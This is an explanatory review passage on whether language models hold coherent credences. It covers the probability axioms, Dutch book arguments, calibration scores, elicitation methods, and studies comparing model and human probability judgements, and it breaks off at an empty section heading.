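# Do language models have coherent beliefs? Evidence from stated probabilities, calibration and choices under risk

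## What coherent belief means and how it is tested in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask these systems, for example, how likely it is that a share price will fall next week or that a rash points to an infection. The reply is often a number or a word like "probably", and it looks like a report of how strongly the system believes something. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and express it as a number from 0 to 1.

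An agent's credences are supposed to fit with one another, with the facts and with the agent's choices. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 70% likely should think a dry day 30% likely. About 70% of the claims they make with that confidence should turn out true. And if getting wet is bad enough, they should take an umbrella. Researchers have tested language models on all three, and the tests measure what a model writes and chooses. Whether these measurements reveal beliefs is a further, philosophical question. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), for instance, treats coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

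### From a distribution over tokens to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For any text it receives, the network computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of the question "Who directed Fight Club?", for which the program might pick "David" and then "Fincher". It produces longer answers in the same way, one token at a time.

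The user controls one setting in the formula, the temperature T. A token with logit x gets the probability exp(x/T), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Yes" and "No", and the logit of "Yes" is higher by 1. "Yes" then has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2, although neither the network nor the question has changed. As T approaches 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1.

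Random sampling of tokens is the main reason the same question can get different answers in different sessions. A session is one conversation, whose text no other conversation can see. A model that reasons at length before answering samples many tokens, and two chains of reasoning may end in different numbers. Some variation remains even at a temperature of 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces it mainly to server load. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the server handles in one batch. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen and everything after it.

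If a coherence test asks both questions of a pair in one conversation, the model can see its first answer and need only subtract it from 1. Andrews and Sarkar therefore put each question in its own session in their main set-up, which also resembles ordinary use, where different people ask related questions with no shared context. With separate sessions, random variation alone will make the answers disagree a little. Li, He and Li (2026) measured this effect in *Beyond Calibration* for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked whether a label applied to a passage and, separately, whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, while variation between identical requests would account for a difference of only about 0.013.

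### The probability axioms and the Dutch book

A set of credences is coherent if it satisfies the axioms of probability, so that one probability distribution could have produced all of them. The axioms are that no probability is below 0, that a statement that must be true has probability 1, and that if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

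Most tests use one of three consequences. The simplest is that complements sum to 1: "rain or no rain" must be true, and its two halves exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to 1. Next, a conjunction is never likelier than either of its parts. Rain can come with wind or without it, so the probability of rain is the probability of rain with wind plus that of rain without wind, and the first of these cannot exceed the total. The law of total probability extends the same idea to conditional probabilities, that is, probabilities on the supposition that something else is true:

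P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B)

Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.3, and says a match will be called off with probability 0.8 if it rains and 0.1 if it does not. By the law of total probability, the agent's probability that the match is called off should be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31, so an answer of 0.5 would be incoherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applied this law to seven frontier models and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold.

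Researchers test whether a model's probabilities are coherent by taking an identity the probabilities should satisfy, moving every term to one side, and measuring how far the result is from zero. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for P(A) + P(not A) − 1 and for P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). Researchers don't need to know whether A is true, so the test is easy to run and works on questions about the future or questions with no answer key.

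The size of a violation depends on the scale. Answers close to 0 or 1 leave little room for a gap, as Li and colleagues point out, so a very confident system can look coherent simply because it is confident. Some researchers therefore also use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale a move from 1% to 2% is a step of 0.70 and a move from 33% to 50% a step of 0.71, so the two count about equally. (In the example with "Yes" and "No", the difference of 1 between the logits is exactly the log-odds of "Yes" at T = 1.)

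The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability axioms uses bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. The agent would then consider 0.70 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.50 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. If the agent buys both from a bookmaker for 1.20, exactly one ticket pays 1, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If the credences summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the agent instead. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. According to de Finetti's theorem, credences are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence in language models by the arbitrage profit, which is the gain a bettor could guarantee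 per unit staked.

The Dutch book argument is weaker than it looks as an argument about money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the agent can refuse to bet, that a clever bookmaker may never turn up, and that somebody could just as well take the opposite side of every bet and give the incoherent agent a certain gain. Ramsey and de Finetti, who started the argument, both understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, which the monetary loss only reveals. The agent in the example is inconsistent because it values a certain payment of 1 at 1.20 when it comes as two tickets. This reading is also the one that matters for a language model that never places a bet, because its user gets a different number, and perhaps makes a different decision, depending on which of two equivalent questions the user asked.

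### Calibration and the scoring of probabilities

Beliefs can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster is terrible but perfectly coherent. Calibration, by contrast, measures how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. With perfect calibration, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right.

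Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of them are right. The usual summary of how far confidence is from accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) uses the standard definition. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Here the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

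The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The five answers with 0.9 confidence, four of them right, contribute 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85. The five with 0.6 confidence, two of them right, contribute 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40. The score is therefore 2.25/10 = 0.225.

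Two other sets of confidences for the same ten answers illustrate the difference. The last column shows the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count half).

| Confidence for the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
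| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Giving all ten answers a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, since six are right, but it doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The ECE is zero despite this flaw. The Brier score also reflects how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, and it is worse for the uniform 0.6 than for the original, overconfident probabilities.

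The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its actual credence. If the credence is p and the report is r, the expected penalty is p(1−r)² + (1−p)r², which equals (r−p)² + p(1−p). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r = p. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between report and outcome is not proper. Under that rule, an agent with a credence of 0.7 could lower its expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

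Proper scoring rules also connect accuracy to coherence. Li and colleagues cite the result that incoherent forecasts are dominated under such rules, meaning that some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. In the rain example, the agent's credences are 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. If it rains, they receive squared penalties of 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, while credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have received 0.32. If it stays dry, the totals are 0.74 and 0.72, so the agent can know before seeing the weather that the coherent pair would score better.

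### From a probability to a choice

To act on a credence, an agent that maximises expected payoff also needs a decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than doing nothing. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers the payoff by 1 and getting soaked lowers it by 5. If the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home lowers the payoff by 5p on average, so the agent does better to carry it when p is above 0.2. In general, the threshold is C/(C + B), where C is what the action loses, compared with doing nothing, if the statement is false, and B is what it gains if the statement is true. For the umbrella, C is 1 and B is 5 − 1 = 4.

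The same formula covers abstention, which means declining to answer when the rules allow it. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstention earns 0, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If a wrong answer loses nothing, the threshold drops to 0 and even a wild guess is worth making. As *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes, Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that when developers grade models' answers only as right or wrong, they reward guessing over any expression of uncertainty.

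Action consistency is agreement between a model's choices and the probabilities it states. To test it, an experimenter needs to know the payoffs as well as the stated probability, and must assume that the model cares only about the average payoff. A model that dislikes risk could reasonably abstain at a stated probability of 0.8, even if the threshold for acting based on average payoff is 0.75.

### Four ways to obtain a credence

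All of this requires a number for the credence but, as Li and colleagues put it, "An LLM has no single probability for an answer." Researchers have to obtain a number by some procedure (the elicitation), and they mostly use token probabilities, frequencies over repeated samples, verbal confidence or choices.

Token probabilities come directly from the model's output distribution. The experimenter writes "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and records the probability of "True". In a multiple-choice test, the experimenter takes the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescales them to sum to 1. Keeling and Street identify a problem with extending this method to every possible answer. "Sure" and "absolutely" affirm a statement just as "Yes" does, so the experimenter should add their probabilities together. Some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the experimenter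 should leave those out and rescale the rest. But "probably" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the statement, and nobody has a rule for combining 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably".

The token probability of an answer also depends heavily on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers of five open models on four datasets and varied only the context in which they read the token probability. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token probabilities or stated confidence had the lower ECE. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its first token is not the probability of its final answer, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out. Outsiders also cannot get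 token probabilities from many commercial models.

Repeated sampling needs no such access. If 95 of 100 sessions produce "David Fincher", the estimate is 95%. For one-token answers from unmodified sampling, this approaches the token probability as the number of samples grows. When the model reasons at length before answering, repeated sampling covers more than the token probability does, because each sample can take a different path to the answer. Precise estimates require many samples, though. Terranova and colleagues used ten per question, which gives a standard error of about 0.14 if the true frequency is 0.7. Temperature also distorts the estimate: a "Yes" given in 73% of samples at T = 1 is given in 88% at T = 0.5. Keeling and Street think one can defend T = 1, the usual value in training, as the natural choice. They worry more that no known mechanism makes the spread of answers reflect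 a credence. A person who is 73% sure that the answer is "Yes" would normally answer "Yes" every time.

The most direct way to find out how confident a model is in a claim is to ask it. Any chat model can state its verbal confidence, which is a probability or degree of certainty written out as text. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that the stated probabilities fall mostly between 80% and 100% and are mostly multiples of 5. Newer models also give round numbers. Li and colleagues collected 960 stated probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. Models can also express confidence in words, but these are vague. When Terranova and colleagues asked ten English speakers what range of confidence a hedged answer conveyed, the average range was 23 percentage points wide.

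Models also generate verbal confidence in the same way as any other text, so a model might write "90%" only in imitation of a careful human author. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence than the confidence implicit in token probabilities. Terranova and colleagues found the same order on multiple-choice questions with 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, verbal hedges and stated percentages. When the models wrote free answers, however, verbal hedges had a lower expected calibration error (0.490) than token probabilities (0.537), which in running text partly measure how fluent a phrase is. The ranking is therefore specific to a task and a class of models, and it would be rash to extend it to the much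 larger frontier systems.

An agent's credence can be inferred from its choices, a method economists would recognise. A researcher offers bets at different prices, or sets penalties of different sizes, and observes where the agent switches. A model that answers when the threshold is 0.75 and abstains when it is 0.9 behaves as if its credence lay in between. Keeling and Street mention the theory behind this method, Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility with one unique credence function. But a single choice can depend on more than credence. A model may abstain because its credence is low, because it is cautious, or because of how the instructions are worded.

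In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded models' confidence on questions with no option to abstain, then added the option and fitted the confidence threshold that best explained each model's abstentions. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions, which left little evidence from which to infer a credence. In the four remaining models, token probabilities and verbal confidence each helped to predict abstention independently of the other, and recordings of internal activity indicated that both capture only part of a richer internal signal.

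How coherent a model appears can depend on how its probabilities are measured. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to 1. When they used token probabilities, the sums averaged about 0.74 and the average distance from 1 was 0.293, compared with about 1.05 and 0.122 when they used verbal confidence on the same pairs. An incoherence found by one method therefore partly reflects the method. Ku and colleagues make the same point using cognitive science's distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance on a particular test. A failure under one wording or evaluation method may be only weak evidence about the ability.

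### Three separate questions

Coherence, calibration and action consistency are easy to confuse because an ideal agent has all three, but a model can have some without the others. In this invented example, 50 of 100 days are cloudy and 50 are clear, and it rains on 45 of the cloudy days and 5 of the clear ones. The umbrella threshold is 0.2, as before. Each morning, each of three imaginary models answers two questions, in separate sessions, and decides whether to take an umbrella.

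| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will it rain?" | 0.9 if cloudy, 0.1 if clear | 0.9 every day | 0.9 if cloudy, 0.1 if clear |
| "Will it stay dry?" | 0.5 every day | 0.1 every day | 0.1 if cloudy, 0.9 if clear |
| Umbrella | as the last stated number requires | every day | every day |
| Coherent | no | yes | yes |
| Calibrated | yes | no | yes |
| Action consistent | yes | yes | no |

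Model A's probabilities match the outcomes on both questions: it rains on 45 of the 50 cloudy days and 5 of the 50 clear ones, and 50 of the 100 days are dry. Yet its two answers sum to 1.4 on cloudy days and 0.6 on clear ones. On a clear morning, it leaves the umbrella at home if asked the first question but takes it if asked the second. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, constructs a more extreme case, in which the answers to one question are always 0 or 1 and always correct, while the answer to its negation is always 0.5. Kato also proves that if a model is calibrated on every question, its average answers must be coherent, though its answers in any single case need not be. Model A's averages are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1.

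Model B puts the chance of rain at 0.9, but it rains on half the days. The model would still pass any test that only compares its answers with each other. An experimenter needs the weather records to detect the error.

Model C's stated probabilities are faultless, but it doesn't act on them. On the 50 clear days it states a probability of 0.1, which is below the threshold for taking the umbrella, and it takes the umbrella anyway. Over the 100 days this costs 100. If it had acted on its stated probabilities, the total cost would have been 75, with 50 for the umbrella on cloudy days and 25 for five soakings on clear ones.

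## The first tests of whether stated probabilities add up

Some of the earliest experiments on language models tested only coherence. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use the tests and argue about how to explain the results.

### Models trained only on rankings

Internet text comes from many people who contradict each other and themselves, so it is hard to tell where any incoherence in a model trained on it comes from. In 2023 Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, avoided this problem by creating the training text themselves. They invented a language with 200 names and two relation words, R and S. "a R b" places a before b in a ranking, and "a S b" places a after b. They simulated 15 authors, each with a consistent ranking, who agreed on some items and differed on others, and generated 100,000 short texts from them.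 They did this 60 times and trained a separate T5 model, a type that learns to fill in missing words, on each collection.

The researchers measured the model's credence in "a R b" by blanking out the middle word and reading off the probability the model gave to R. To get a conditional credence, they put other sentences in front of the blank.

The credences in a statement and its negation summed to about 1, but this test was easy to pass. The negation of "a R b" is "a S b", so both numbers come from the same blank, and the probabilities of all tokens for one blank sum to 1 by construction. The model only had to learn that only R or S fits there. The trained models did poorly on two harder tests, although every simulated author was consistent. One tested whether a conditional credence stayed the same when the order of two premises changed, and the other tested whether P(A if B) × P(B) equaled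 P(B if A) × P(A).

Some models also broke more than 15% of the transitivity constraints, which require the credence in "a before c" to be at least the product of the credences in "a before b" and "b before c". Betz and Richardson acknowledge that this requirement is not a law of probability. Suppose three authors rank the items abc, bca and cab, and a model's credence in each statement equals the share of authors who agree with it. Its credences are then 2/3 for "a before b", 2/3 for "b before c" and 1/3 for "a before c". These credences are coherent but break the constraint, because 1/3 is less than 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

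The researchers then had each model write texts starting from statements it gave a high credence, and trained it on the best of its own sentences. Over 300 rounds, this substantially reduced the violations in the two harder tests. When the researchers introduced a statement that contradicted the authors' shared ranking, the models came to accept it and adjusted their other credences roughly as Bayesian learning requires. Without the self-training, the new statement left their credences incoherent.

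Betz and Richardson conclude that these models are epistemic agents with degrees of belief. They aimed to show only that some suitably trained language model can be rational, and one example is enough for that. Their models use a language with one kind of sentence, so they are very different from a chat model that answers questions about the weather.

### The human pattern

People's probability judgments often fail to add up too. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked people to rank statements about her by probability. In some versions, more than 80% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". This ranking is a mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is also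 a bank teller.

Linda's description was designed to produce the error. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reports that the error rate is typically 10% to 50% in experiments that rule out misunderstandings of "probability" and "and". The rates were 49% and 46% in two experiments where people judged the chances of Irish weather.

Costello and Watts think people reason by the rules of probability but with noisy memories. In their model, a person estimates the chance of rain by counting remembered days with rain, and misreads each memory with a small probability d. If the true share of rainy days is p, the average estimate is (1 − 2d)p + d, which is too high for rare events and too low for common ones. Estimates also vary from one occasion to the next, so when "rain" and "rain and wind" are almost equally likely, the estimate for "rain and wind" will sometimes be higher. If both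 estimates are equally noisy, this can happen at most half the time, so the model does not explain the 80% rate in the Linda problem. Costello and Watts attribute that rate to confounding features of the task.

Their main evidence comes from sums in which the noise should cancel. The sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) has two added and two subtracted terms, so the extra d's cancel and the sum should average zero. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average was 0.66 in the first experiment and −3.90 in the second, despite the many conjunction fallacies in the same data. Sums with one more added term than subtracted terms should average d, and those with two more should average 2d. The results fitted this pattern well. People with a larger estimated d also committed the conjunction fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57).

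### The same sums for GPT and LLaMA

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied these sums to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and to two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other half were about political, economic or technological developments by 2025, such as "Britain left the EU" and "Greece left the EU".

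For each pair of events, A and B, Zhu and Griffiths asked the models for the probabilities of A, B, A and B, A and not B, B and not A, and A or B. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not reason in writing first. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into eight sums that should all be zero. Two of these sums add as many terms as they subtract, four add one more than they subtract, and two add two more.

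The deviations from zero followed the human pattern in all four models. The balanced sums stayed closest to zero. The others were positive and grew with the surplus, which means the models gave the parts of an event more total probability than the whole. Larger models deviated less, but none was coherent. Zhu and Griffiths found only slightly more incoherence at a temperature of 1 than at 0, so the random choice of tokens can't be the main cause.

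Zhu and Griffiths point out that a model could produce this pattern simply by answering 0.5 to every question, which would give 0.5 on the sums with one surplus term and 1 on those with two. They therefore also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1 to measure how much the answers varied. The variance was highest for events with an average answer near 0.5 and fell towards both ends of the scale, forming an inverted U like the one found in human answers. The curve was lower and wider for the larger models, so their answers varied less and were less concentrated in the middle of the scale.

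The inverted U is weaker evidence than it might seem, because answers between 0 and 1 with an average of m cannot have a variance above m(1 − m). The variance must therefore be small when the average is near 0 or 1, whatever process produces the answers. Only the higher variance in the middle is informative, and five answers per question give a rough estimate of it.

### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu and Griffiths explain both patterns with a theory of human judgement from *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020). Their example is a person at a village fair who wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stick. The person remembers or imagines N throws and counts the successes. With only one imagined throw, the share of successes would be 0 or 1, which is far too extreme, so a sensible person combines the count with a prior, an expectation held before seeing any evidence.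 In the model, this is equivalent to adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3.

If the person's underlying probability is p, the average judgement is (Np + β)/(N + 2β). The prior pulls it towards one half, less strongly when N is large. With N = 10 and β = 1, the formula becomes (10p + 1)/12. The table applies it to an invented set of coherent probabilities.

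| Event | Underlying probability | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 4/12 |
| Wind | 0.5 | 6/12 |
| Rain and wind | 0.2 | 3/12 |
| Rain without wind | 0.1 | 2/12 |
| Wind without rain | 0.3 | 4/12 |
| Rain or wind | 0.6 | 7/12 |

The judgements for rain and no rain, 4/12 and (7 + 1)/12 = 8/12, still sum to 1, because the pull raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. But with rain as A and wind as B, P(A) − P(A and B) − P(A and not B) is 4/12 − 3/12 − 2/12 = −1/12, although it should be zero. (Zhu and Griffiths write this sum with the signs reversed, so it comes out at +1/12.) Every judgement contains the same constant, β/(N + 2β), which is 1/12 here, and this sum subtracts one more judgement than it adds. The constants cancel in the balanced sum, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which is 4/12 + 6/12 − 3/12 − 7/12 = 0. The judgements for rain with wind, rain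 without wind and wind without rain add up to 9/12, which is 2/12 more than the single judgement for "rain or wind", because they contain the constant three times instead of once.

The variance of the judgements is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2β)², an inverted U that peaks at p = 0.5. Zhu and colleagues explain frequent conjunction fallacies by suggesting that people may imagine fewer samples for a conjunction, because each sample takes more checking. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1 and its conjunction with another event 0.08. If people imagine ten samples for the event and four for the conjunction, their average judgements are 0.17 and 0.22, so the conjunction seems more likely.

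Zhu and Griffiths base a possible explanation for this behavior on another theorem of de Finetti's. If the order of a sequence's items does not affect its probability, predicting the next item is equivalent to inferring a hidden quantity from the earlier items and predicting from that. They suggest that the hidden quantity is the event's probability, in which case next-word prediction would use a prior, as the Sampler does. Word order does matter, and they concede that the assumption may not strictly hold for tokens. They also examined only the models' outputs and did not look in the networks for anything that corresponds to N or β. Their mechanism for the Sampler is therefore a conjecture, although the Sampler fits the models' answers.

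### Sampling, noise or imitation

The Bayesian Sampler and the noisy-memory model give the same average for every event in the table if d = β/(N + 2β), which is 1/12 here, so we cannot use the eight sums to distinguish them. Zhu and Griffiths accept this but prefer the Sampler because of its link to Bayesian inference.

The inverted U in the variance is evidence against Costello and Watts's original model, in which the person goes through all their memories for every estimate and the variance is the same for all events. But it fits a version in which the person draws a random sample of memories before misreading some of them, because the variance then also peaks in the middle.

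Conditional probabilities are a better test. In the noisy-memory model, a person finds the chance of ice on a frosty day by dividing two noisy counts, and on average the results still satisfy the law of total probability. The Sampler pulls conditional probabilities towards one half, as it does other probabilities, so its average judgements can break that law. Suppose 10% of days are icy and 10% are frosty, and 90% of the frosty days are icy. With N = 10 and β = 1, the direct judgement for ice averages 0.17, but combining the judgements for frosty and frost-free days, weighted by the judged chance of each, gives 0.22.

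Zhu and colleagues put questions of this kind to 59 students, using the pairs "icy" and "frosty" and "normal" and "typical". The noisy-memory model predicted that eight sums would be zero, but seven were not. They deviated as the Sampler predicts, upwards for the rare pair and downwards for the common one. The Sampler also best fitted the average answers of 40 of the 59 students. When the researchers fitted the full spread of each student's answers and allowed large samples, this advantage disappeared, and the noisy-memory model did better in a second experiment with less closely related events. The dispute is still open even for people, and Zhu and Griffiths did not ask their language models any conditional questions.

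A simpler explanation is that the models copied human errors from human text. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus (2023) gave GPT models 61 reasoning and judgement problems for which a theory of human thinking predicts particular answers, both right and wrong. GPT-3 gave the predicted answer on 59% of them, GPT-3.5 on 77% and GPT-4 on 75%. Koralus attributes this to patterns of thought in the training text. If people write down probabilities that are biased towards one half, a model that predicts their writing well would show the same bias without sampling anything.

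To separate imitation from the Sampler, someone could train a model on text in which all the stated probabilities are coherent. The pull towards one half should then disappear if it comes from imitation alone, but remain if it comes from a prior built into the prediction process. Betz and Richardson ran a similar experiment, but did not test for this pull. Their models became incoherent even though every author in the training text was consistent, so human error is not the only possible source of incoherence.

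Newer models resemble people less. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with people on 210 everyday inferences, each rated by 25 to 30 participants. The models consistently failed to reproduce the spread of people's answers. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) also found differences, in a comparison that covered conjunctions, disjunctions and complements. Imitation is therefore a poor general theory of current models. These results are weaker evidence about GPT-4, which gave Zhu and Griffiths only a number, without reasoning.

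### Statements and their negations

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked for the probabilities of 517 claims whose truth is uncertain, and of their negations. Zhu and Griffiths had never asked for the probability that a single event would not happen. One of the 517 claims was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o wrote the claims, along with a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each, and Freedman and Toni checked them by hand.

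They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and five smaller open models, and obtained probabilities in four ways. The first was to ask directly and average five answers. The second added "Let's think step by step" to the question. In the third, the model wrote arguments for and against the claim, then arguments for and against those, and rated the strength of each. A formula then combined the ratings. The fourth, which worked only for the two GPT models, averaged the five most likely number tokens, weighting each by its probability.

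| Elicitation | Claim and negation miss 100% by over 10 points: average of seven models | The same, GPT-4o | More specific claim gets a lower probability: average of seven models | The same, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 59% | 58% | 66% |
| Step by step | 73% | 56% | 58% | 66% |
| Arguments for and against | 71% | 61% | 58% | 62% |
| Number tokens | not tested | 58% | not tested | 76% |

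The method made little difference to the sums. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, did worst when asked directly, with sums off by more than 10 points for 94% of the claims. The models did better with the more general versions of the claims. When asked directly, they gave the more general version a higher probability than the original 72% of the time on average.

The results for specific and general claims somewhat overstate the models' incoherence, because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures. They reasoned that their versions of a claim always differed in likelihood. But the probability axioms allow ties, and a model that favours round numbers will produce ties even if its underlying credences are in the right order.

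The failures on negations are harder to excuse, and they are a problem for the Bayesian Sampler. The Sampler's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to 1 on average, so only random variation can make a sum miss 1. With N = 10, β = 1 and five answers averaged as in the direct method, at most about 19% of the sums would miss by more than 10 points. Even a single imagined sample per answer would raise this only to about 34%. The observed figure was 72%, which suggests that these language models treated a claim and its negation as loosely related questions. A symmetrical pull towards one half does not explain this.

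Freedman and Toni thought the failures were too large to assume that further scaling would remove them entirely. The seven recent models in *Latent Coherence* almost always pass simple checks of whether their probabilities sum to 1.

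## Language model forecasts treated as betting prices

The tests described so far check one rule at a time, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. De Finetti's theorem makes it possible to check all the rules together. Suppose a model has stated a probability for every event on a finite list. As Andrews (2026) presents the theorem in *Revealed Rationality*, nobody can combine bets at those probabilities into a Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability.

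If such a distribution exists, every bet at the stated prices has an average payoff of zero under it, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive average, so none can exist. The proof of the converse is geometric. With the events "rain" and "no rain", there are only two possible outcomes, which we can write as the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the mixtures of these points, which form the line segment between them, where the probabilities sum to 1. A forecast of (0.7, 0.5) is off that line because its probabilities sum to 1.2. A flat boundary can separate any forecast outside the coherent set from that set, and the boundary's coefficients are the stakes of a Dutch book.

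The theorem can be applied without knowing which events happen. This makes it attractive for evaluating forecasts, which people often want years before anyone can grade them against outcomes.

### Logical checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tried to find mistakes in systems that are better at a task than their examiners. Their clearest example was Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess at a superhuman level. Its evaluation of a position sometimes changed when they rotated or mirrored the board, even in positions without pawns or castling, where this makes no difference to the game. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

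They then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants. Besides checking negations, they compared answers to different wordings of the same question and asked for quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028 and so on. They also checked whether the forecasts followed Bayes' rule, which requires P(A if B) × P(B) to equal P(B if A) × P(A). They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

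| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mean score | Strong violations, GPT-4 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 0.34 | 10.9% | 0.10 |
| Different wordings | 30.8% | 0.21 | 12.5% | 0.13 |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 0.23 | 16.0% | 0.11 |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 0.28 | 58.8% | 0.25 |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on everything except Bayes' rule. The scoring partly explains this exception. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 gives a score of 0.2. To get the same score on the negation check, the two probabilities must add up to 0.2 more or less than 1. We can therefore compare the two models within a row of the table, but we can't compare scores between rows to conclude that GPT-4 was five times worse at Bayes' rule than at negation.

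Fluri and colleagues repeated the wording test with four identical copies of each question to see how much of this was chance. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. They also prompted the model to write out the opposite question first and answer both. This helped only on the negation test, where GPT-4's strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. Its strong violations between wordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its consistency with Bayes' rule did not improve.

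### Ten checks scored in the same unit

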